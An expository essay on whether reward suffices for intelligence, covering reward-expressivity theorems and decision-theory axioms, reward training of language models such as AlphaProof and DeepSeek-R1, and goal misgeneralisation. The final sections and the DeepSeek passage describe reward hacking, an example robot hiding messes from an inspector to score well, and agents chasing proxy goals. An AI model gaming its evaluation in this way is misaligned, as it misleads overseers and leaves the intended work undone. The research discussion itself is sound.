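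They also considered caution. Many people would prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this preference with a curved function of the total, such as its square root. The guaranteed points then score √5 = 2.24, and the gamble scores √11 / 2 = 1.66. But for someone who already has 100 points, the guaranteed points score √105 = 10.25, and the gamble scores (√111 + √100) / 2 = 10.27. The best choice depends on how many points the agent already has, which the state may not record.

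Skalse and Abate proved that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns can differ only in scale and by an added constant. So Alice can't make an ordinary reward cautious by writing another Markov reward whose return is the square root of the original return. She can do it in some environments where only one route leads to each state, because the state then records the past.

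Modal tasks, Skalse and Abate's third group, depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is "You should always be able to return to the start." In a house that Alice knows, she can list the rooms with no way back and penalise Bob for entering them. But if the cellar is one of those rooms, the same penalty would be wrong in a house where the cellar has a second exit. Skalse and Abate proved that a modal task always has an ordinary reward in any given environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. Alice would have to map each house before writing its reward, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent that learns by exploring. Empowerment is a modal reward, since it measures what an agent could bring about.

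Skalse and Abate point out that researchers already have special algorithms for some tasks in each of the three groups. An agent may therefore still be able to learn a task that has no Markov reward.

### Stating goals and acquiring abilities

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence whose meaning is a ranking of policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. On this view, Markov rewards are a language that makes calculation easy but can't express everything. Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem by implying that every finite environment has an inexpressible task. In an environment with only one state, a designer can express any set of acceptable policies by giving all acceptable actions the same reward and all other actions a lower one.

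Sutton's reward hypothesis doesn't require the reward to be Markov, so its defenders can answer the lamp example by letting the reward depend on the previous button. Some preferences still can't be expressed this way, because they violate the consistency conditions that a scalar reward requires.

None of these results bears on whether pursuing one reward produces general intelligence. Abel and colleagues left to future work the question of whether reward can produce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition".

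## The axioms a goal must satisfy to be a reward, settled in 2023

In the lamp task, Alice judged Bob's policies, but other researchers start from the outcomes she wants. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible outcomes and ask what conditions the ranking must meet for a reward to reproduce it. (A goal may require more than a ranking, but that is a separate question.) Four of these conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

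### Four axioms about gambles

A ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what to do when results are uncertain. Someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate hasn't yet told us whether they would take a banana or a coin toss between an apple and chocolate. The theorem therefore concerns rankings of gambles, each of which gives every outcome a probability. It has four axioms:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone can be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but can't have no view.
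2. **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
3. **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails".
4. **Continuity.** If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

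A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the gamble with the higher average utility always ranks higher. For example, we can give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If a banana is as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, its utility is 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, but once we make it, the utility of every other outcome is fixed.

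For an agent that acts over many steps, an outcome is a whole history. The four axioms give each history a score, and Bowling and colleagues' rule turns that score into a reward that may depend on everything that has happened. But the axioms don't relate a history's score to the score it would have with one more step added at the start. A Markov reward requires such a relation, because the return is the first step's reward plus the discounted return from the rest.

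### When one discount factor isn't enough

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) imagined an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0, and the low path 100. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

These values seem reasonable, but a reward with a fixed discount factor may not fit them if the state records only which path the agent is on. Suppose starting down from the high path at once is worth 70, and taking one more step along it first is worth 60. With γ = 0.9, the reward for that step has to be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Walking the high path forever would then be worth −3 ÷ 0.1 = −30, when it should be worth 50. In Pitis's example, the high path comes out at −30 and the middle path at −20, which is the wrong order, and no other fixed γ below 1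 corrects the order.

Pitis let the discount depend on the state and action. A step on the high path then has a reward r and its own discount Γ, which must satisfy 60 = r + 70Γ and 50 = r + 50Γ, so Γ = 0.5 and r = 25.

He derived this form from seven axioms, the four above and three about planning. An agent must be indifferent between policies that would lead to identical behaviour. Its ranking of plans for the next step must stay the same once it has acted. And what it does in the very distant future must make almost no difference. The value of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is then

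U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected U of the next state under Π)

Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Pitis also proved that, for any fixed γ below 1, some Markov reward gives the correct best policy and its correct value. The reward of −3 is an example, but it still gets the endless walk along the high path wrong, because the guarantee doesn't cover the ranking of worse policies. Pitis adds that every intelligent agent that will ever exist may have to settle for such a reward.

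Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reached a similar formula by adding a single axiom to the original four. Memorylessness requires that if two futures start from the same state, the past doesn't affect which of them is better. It leads to

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

Here t is a transition (a state, an action and the next state), τ is what follows it, and t·τ is t followed by τ. The multiplier m(t) is a positive number that scales the value of everything after t. For example, a hiker who sprains an ankle may still prefer a mountain view to a car park but care only half as much. If the state records only where the hiker is, the sprain has to be represented by a multiplier of 0.5, because subtracting points for it would leave the difference in value between the view and the car park unchanged.

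Even a Markovian ranking may need two signals, a reward and a multiplier. To get a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, under which the past can't affect how much better one future is than another. The hiker satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. Goals that concern only the final state, such as winning at chess, satisfy an even stronger condition. Figure skating doesn't meet it, because the judges score the whole performance.

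### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues posted *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* in December 2022 and published it at a machine-learning conference in 2023. They defined a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories of the agent's observations and actions. The environment doesn't have to be Markov. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the distribution of histories it produces always ranks at least as high as the other's.

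Their fifth axiom is temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all distributions A and B,

[1/(γ(t)+1)] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(γ(t)+1)] B ∼ [1/(γ(t)+1)] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(γ(t)+1)] A

The sign ∼ means "is exactly as good as", and the fractions are probabilities. The formula means that putting t in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). Bowling and colleagues write this as a comparison of gambles because a ranking shows the strength of a preference only when it includes gambles.

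Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t has a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.5. Then t·A is worth 2 + 5 = 7 and t·B is worth 2 + 2 = 4. The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The left side is worth (2 × 7 + 4) ÷ 3 = 6, and the right side is worth (2 × 4 + 10) ÷ 3 = 6.

When γ(t) is 1, both probabilities are one half. Suppose you have an even chance of going to a concert or to the dentist, and you can choose which of the two will start with a ten-minute queue. The chance of queuing is the same either way, so an agent that doesn't discount should not mind which one is delayed.

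This axiom covers both of the earlier ones. Bowling and colleagues show that it amounts to additivity if γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number.

Their theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, and the distribution with the higher average u always ranks higher. The reward is unique except for its scale.

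The proof starts from the utility u that the first four axioms supply. We can set the utility of the empty history, in which nothing happens, to 0, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. In the fifth axiom, we substitute h for A and the empty history for B, then take the expected utility of each side and multiply by γ(t) + 1. The result is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Applying this equation to each later step gives the discounted return.

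Conversely, suppose we have a Markov reward. Preferences based on average utility always satisfy the first four axioms. The equation also implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A, so it equals u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) too. Moving the negative terms to the opposite sides and dividing by γ(t) + 1 gives the fifth axiom.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that works out the reward by asking for break-even gambles. It finds the discount by asking what a step is worth once and twice in a row. If one is worth 2 and two are worth 3, the discount is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. (For a step worth nothing, this would mean dividing by zero.)

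"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" describes its result as neither a confirmation nor a refutation of the hypothesis. A goal that breaks an axiom can't be expressed as a Markov reward. The lamp goal breaks one because pressing button 1 when the lamp is red reverses which button is better when it is green, and a discount between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference but can't reverse it.

The result also fits Sutton's "cumulative sum" only loosely, because the discount may differ from step to step. Someone has to either give the agent these discounts along with the rewards or multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts first. In the second case, the number the agent receives depends on earlier steps, so it may no longer be Markov from the agent's perspective.

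### Values that have no common scale

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to question completeness. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. Happiness and justice may likewise have no overall order, and it is hard to say in what respect one would compare a walk on the beach with breakfast.

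A small bonus can test whether someone who can't choose between two options is just indifferent, as a defender might say. Suppose a student can't decide between careers in law and music, and then the law firm adds $500 to its offer. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the student would now choose law, but many people would still be undecided. Chang thinks such options may be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equally good. A number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so no reward can express parity.

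### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gamble B** | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| **Gamble C** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gamble D** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

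Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of five million seems better than an 11% chance of one million. But A and B have the same prize on tickets 1–89, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A has the same prizes as C, and B the same as D. Under independence, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

No utility function can fit both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and preferring D to C means the first product is smaller.

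The independence axiom rules out only some kinds of caution, so Abel and colleagues go too far in concluding that it rules out risk-sensitive goals. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last will turn down many favourable bets without breaking the axiom. But maximising the average minus three times the variance does break it. By that measure, a certain 1 beats a certain 0. Independence requires that order to hold when each option is replaced by a coin toss between it and 0. However, the toss between 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and loses to the other toss, which always gives 0.

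Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem with penalizing variance to the fifth axiom, and say that adding information to the state solves it. In their example, an agent gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it got, so it has to remember the first result. A reward can produce this behaviour if the state includes that result, but the goal still violates the independence axiom, so the reward won't rank all the other policies correctly.

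Limits on averages also break independence. Suppose a courier wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using no more than 10 litres of fuel on average. Route A delivers 5 parcels on 10 litres, and route B delivers 8 on 12 litres, so only A is allowed. Route C delivers 2 parcels on 6 litres. An equal mixture of A and C averages 3.5 parcels on 8 litres, and an equal mixture of B and C averages 5 on 9 litres. Both mixtures are allowed, and the one with B is better. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such goals fall outside the reward hypothesis as they interpret it.

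### Whether breaking an axiom costs anything

The standard defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can end up worse off by its own standards. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate and chocolate to an apple will pay a cent for each swap, and after three swaps will have the same food they started with and three cents less.

The Allais choices allow something similar. Suppose a woman holds gamble C and pays a dollar to swap it for D. If she learns that her ticket is one of 90–100, she has ten chances in eleven of winning five million. If she would rather have a guaranteed million, she pays another dollar to swap back to C. If her ticket is one of 1–89, she wins nothing and has lost the first dollar. Either way, she does worse than if she had kept C.

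But the woman with circular preferences can avoid the loss by planning at the start to refuse the first swap, and sticking to that plan. The student who can't rank law and music can follow a rule never to accept an offer worse than one already turned down. The argument therefore shows only that such people lose if they consider each offer in isolation and someone is there to exploit them. However, the plan and the rule both require remembering earlier choices, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state records them. So these people may be sensible and still have goals that no Markov reward expresses.

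Bowling and colleagues reply differently to the evidence that people are irrational. They distinguish between stating a goal and pursuing it well, so someone with a consistent goal may still choose badly. This reply works for people who want to change one of their answers after seeing the table, but not for those who stand by both answers, which Allais himself thought were reasonable.

### Changing the axioms

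Abel and colleagues say the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since it began as a way of organising research and led to many of the field's best results. They want to abandon the other two dogmas, the focus on environments rather than agents and the idea that learning ends once the agent has found a solution. On reward, they advise designers only to know what the five axioms exclude and to be open to other ways of stating goals.

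In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) examine what happens without the continuity axiom. They introduce an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any gamble among safe outcomes. The goal then needs two numbers, the probability of disaster and the ordinary reward. An agent compares the probability of disaster first and uses reward only to break ties. In their four-step example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but pursues the reward when both routes are equally risky.

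Shakerinava and colleagues proved that even without continuity, some policy that needs no memory or randomness is still best from every starting state, given suitable discounting and finitely many states and actions. Goals with limits on averages don't guarantee such a policy. But an agent whose goal violates continuity would sacrifice any amount of reward to slightly reduce a one-in-a-billion risk, and Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

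Other papers include a record of the past. Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues, in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), adapted the fifth axiom to a single fixed discount. They also studied agents whose state includes a running record of reward, which allows goals such as keeping the total within a range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* gives axioms for ranking plans together with a summary of what has already happened. One axiom, which resembles Pitis's condition on planning, requires that if one plan is at least as good as another whatever happens next, it is also at least as good now.

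Abel and Ho regard the choice of axioms as an open question. They list several ways of stating goals that can express more than a Markov reward, including average reward, temporal logic and programs that compute rewards. They also point out that the 2023 theorem depends on its rule for comparing policies over time, which is one of several possible rules. Under that rule, if the lead switches between two policies forever, neither counts as at least as good as the other, even when the agent can rank every pair of finite histories.

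## What training by reward has produced in language models, from 2022

An agent's reward can satisfy all five axioms even if the agent is good at only a narrow range of tasks. Whether maximising reward produces general ability is a question for experiment, and since 2022 most of the evidence has come from language models. In 2021 Silver and colleagues expected reward to be enough, and imitation and stored data to fall short. Developers then built the most capable systems by combining imitation and stored data with reward, which makes the prediction hard to judge.

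### Prediction first, then reward

A language model first learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast quantity of text, most of it written by people. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model has learned a great deal but only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Language models are trained by reward after pretraining. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer. At first the reward came from human preferences. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, people wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several of its answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings, and the language model learned to write answers that the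 reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can hardly have contained more knowledge, so most of the gain must have come from training it to use its knowledge in the way people wanted.

A reward model only estimates what people would approve of, and long training against it tends to produce answers that score well but are bad. For mathematics and programming, developers turned to verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a program's tests.

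Pretraining makes such a reward usable. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes 16 answers to a problem and each correct one gets a reward of 1. If 4 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, each correct answer gets an adjusted score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the model shifts towards the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This would happen every time with a network that had random weights, because it would write only gibberish.

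### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, stays close to the design of AlphaZero. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which David Silver co-wrote, describes how it works. The system writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The state is Lean's record of what the proof has established and what remains. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Each tactic earns a reward of −1 until the proof is complete or time runs out, so a proof of 12 tactics has a return of −12, and the agent does better with shorter proofs.

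AlphaProof's designers replaced the "cumulative sum" of Sutton's hypothesis with the smallest of several totals. Each tactic counts as −1, so a proof that splits into two parts needing 5 and 9 more tactics scores −9 rather than −14. This scoring rule is much like the utility function that made the relief lorry split its crates.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Reward was used only in the next stage, when AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove some 80 million Lean statements that another language model had translated from about a million problems. Bad translations did no harm, because they still gave AlphaProof statements to work on. This stage took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's processors running for 20 days. Success on competition problems that DeepMind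 had kept out of training rose throughout the stage, from the level reached by imitation.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying again. On two sets of competition problems, this raised its success rate 15 percentage points above that of a search using 12 processor-hours per problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the two systems' combined result was at silver-medal level. The computation took days, whereas contestants get nine hours.

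AlphaProof is good evidence that reward can take a system well past what it learned by imitation, as Silver and colleagues expected. It is weaker evidence that reward could have produced the same ability alone, because people supplied the original problems and the proofs to imitate. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining "an essential foundation" for the later training. AlphaProof is also limited to proving statements in Lean.

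### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek removed the stage of imitating worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company trained by reward directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping to that format. The company did not score the reasoning itself. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

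During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. The training did not directly reward any of these habits, just as AlphaZero learned king safety in chess without being directly rewarded for it.

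But the base model already solved nearly one problem in six before it received any reward. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was poor at writing and answering open-ended questions.

DeepSeek's public model, R1, needed a longer training process. It began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that these human-designed examples improved performance as well as presentation. DeepSeek then alternated between training by reward and training by imitation, and added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores. It used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. So the reward for correct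 answers produced a strong problem-solver, but DeepSeek had to add other rewards and more human data to get a general assistant.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem, in some cases 1,024, and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

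Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, A and B. Training by reward raises its chance on A to 90% but lowers its chance on B to zero.

| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| **After training** | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and interpreting pictures, but that the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts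 fell. The base model also already gave a high probability to the trained model's answers.

Distillation, in which a small model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, had the opposite effect to training by reward. A model that had imitated R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is odd given the 2021 predictions, because imitation widened what a model could do and reward narrowed it. However, R1 had itself learned by reward, so imitation may only have passed on what R1 learned that way.

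One objection is that the base models may have guessed some of their correct answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They could clearly judge the base model's solutions to six hard AIME problems, and five of those problems had at least one sound solution. They also point out that the base models overtook the reward-trained ones in programming too, where guessing is nearly useless because a solution has to pass a set of tests. In reply, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning and counted only answers that passed. By that measure, a reward-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME even at 1,024 attempts.

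Another reply is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed every time. The range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weakest, and did not grow at all on some mathematics tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training by reward can produce new abilities. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result, and suggested that models might need to interact with an environment over many turns to find anything new.

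The distinction between ability and reliability is also hard to maintain on long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one job in 38,000. At 99% a step, it will finish more than one in three. The first model could do each step, but nobody would say that it could do the job. So even if Yue and colleagues are right about short problems, we may not learn much from their result about what reward adds to a model that works for hours.

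### Agents that learned without human data

Systems trained without human data would give a cleaner test of the hypothesis. AlphaZero and MuZero are the best known, but both are game-playing systems. The system in *Absolute Zero* generated its own puzzles, but it doesn't qualify because it started from a model pretrained on human text.

Experiments in the computer game Minecraft allow a rough comparison of training by reward with and without human data. In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent to imitate play from about 70,000 hours of online video, then rewarded it for collecting the items needed for a diamond pickaxe. It learned to make the pickaxe, whereas an agent trained with the same reward from random weights earned almost no reward. But Danijar Hafner and colleagues later built an agent, Dreamer, that found diamonds without any human recordings. It learned a model of the world from its own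 experience and received a point for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond. Dreamer had an easier job, since it could craft an object with a single command while OpenAI's agent used a mouse and keyboard. Even so, human data evidently wasn't essential. The same algorithm, with the same settings, learned more than 150 tasks, though each required training a separate agent.

DeepMind came closer to a single general agent in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its agents practised hundreds of thousands of games in simulated worlds of ramps, blocks and balls, and could then play some games they had not practised, such as hide-and-seek. Their ability was general, but only within this limited kind of world.

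None of these agents learned to hold a conversation, but a defender of the 2021 conjecture can fairly say that they had nobody to talk to. They therefore provide very little evidence for or against the idea that reward alone leads to language.

### Tasks with and without an automatic check

If reward is driving progress, language models should improve fastest where a computer can easily award it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, which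 fits the example of the 100-step job.

In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error that large, a 110-minute horizon could be anywhere from 48 minutes to a little over four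 hours. In mathematics, the strongest models have gone far beyond Olympiad problems and now prove conjectures that had been open for decades.

Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for that comparison. It suggested that the reason was that developers hadn't aimed their reward training at that kind of work. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that training by reward had grown a great deal without any very large jump in ability, although the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135.

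Models do less well when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

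We would expect this gap if reward makes models good at whatever it measures. The gap fits less well with the hope that one simple reward will produce general ability, though a collection of automatically marked problems is much less rich than the environment Silver and colleagues had in mind. Models are also improving at open-ended work. METR rated the test designs of recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That could be a side effect of reward for checkable tasks, but better pretraining or rewards from human preferences could also explain it.

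### What the mixed recipe leaves undecided

The 2021 prediction that imitation would not be enough has held up well for hard problems. AlphaProof and R1-Zero both performed far better than the models they started from, and a system that proves a new theorem is doing more than repeating its training text. Developers of the strongest models also spend heavily on training by trial and error, which they would have little reason to do if imitation alone could produce the same results.

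The prediction that text alone would not be enough for language has proved much less accurate, because today's models get most of their breadth, including their command of language, from pretraining on text. Training by reward has made that knowledge far more useful and has extended it in mathematics and programming. No system has acquired comparable breadth from reward alone.

A defender can still treat pretraining as a substitute for innate knowledge, or as a case of learning by watching others, since the 2021 paper allowed for both. But if the hypothesis is compatible with any amount of training on human text, it gains little support when a model trained on a great deal of that text does well. The success of combining pretraining with training by reward therefore can't show that reward is enough or refute the idea.

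A decisive experiment would have to separate the effects of reward from those of human data. Researchers could put three groups of agents, with the same network and computing budget, into a rich simulated world whose inhabitants talk to each other. The first group would learn only from its own experience, with a reward for collecting pebbles. It could predict its own observations, as Dreamer does, but would start with no human data. The second would only learn to predict records of how people behave in that world, and the third would do this first and then train by reward. The researchers would check that certain unrewarded abilities, such as following speech or taking on an unfamiliar job, help agents collect pebbles, and then test all three groups on those abilities.

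If the first group learned to follow speech and could take on new jobs, that would be strong evidence for the 2021 conjecture. If only the groups with human records did so, their abilities would be due mostly to the records. The first group might fail just because the budget was too small, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several budgets.

A cheaper experiment would be enough to settle the dispute between Yue and colleagues and their critics. Researchers could remove every use of some technique, such as proof by induction, from a model's pretraining text, and then reward the model for solving problems that require the technique. If the model then used induction, it could not have learned it from the pretraining text.

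## Whether trained agents pursue their reward, from 2022

Training by reward may give a system new abilities without making it pursue reward. An agent's "goal" may mean what the designer wanted, the reward signal, or what the trained system pursues. For the kitchen robot, the designer wants a clean kitchen, and the reward is a score from a person who inspects the room. What the robot pursues depends on what it has learned, and might be clear worktops.

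If the inspector never opens the cupboards, the robot can earn full marks by hiding dirty pans in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification, because the reward is an imperfect proxy for what the designer wanted. If the inspector checks everything, but every mess during training happened to be on the worktops, the robot may learn to clear worktops and ignore a spill on the floor. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the robot draws the wrong general lesson from it.

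### How reward changes an agent

Suppose a very simple agent can go left or right. It has one internal signal, of strength 2, that always favours going right, and another, of strength 1, that favours whichever side the coin is on. Each signal has a weight, which starts at zero, so the agent is equally likely to go either way. It goes right, finds a coin there and gets a reward of 10. A basic policy-gradient method, from the same family as GRPO, then changes each weight as follows:

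change in weight = learning rate × reward × (1 − p) × strength of signal

Here p is the probability the agent had given to the action it took. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for going right rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the weight for following the coin rises by 0.5. If the coin is on the right, the total support for going right is now 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, for which the logistic function gives a probability of 92%. If the coin is on the left, the support is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the agent still goes right 82% of the time.

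Reward appears only as a multiplier in the calculation that updates the agent. The agent receives no signal that represents reward, so it can't be trying to get any, but it now repeats what earned the reward. It also learned to go right more strongly than to follow the coin, even though only the coin earned a reward.

### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; published at a conference in 2022) demonstrated the same problem in neural networks. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in a random place, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the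 coin and ran to the end.

In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of such levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent that earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Even one agent may not have a single goal. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated value had learned to associate reward with a particular location.

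More varied training helps. The CoinRun agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

If the revealing levels are too rare, though, they may have little effect on training. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.01 points per level on average, so its average score is still very close to the best possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average reward can leave the wrong goal in place for this reason. It also proves that minimising the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best possible score is robust to the problem.

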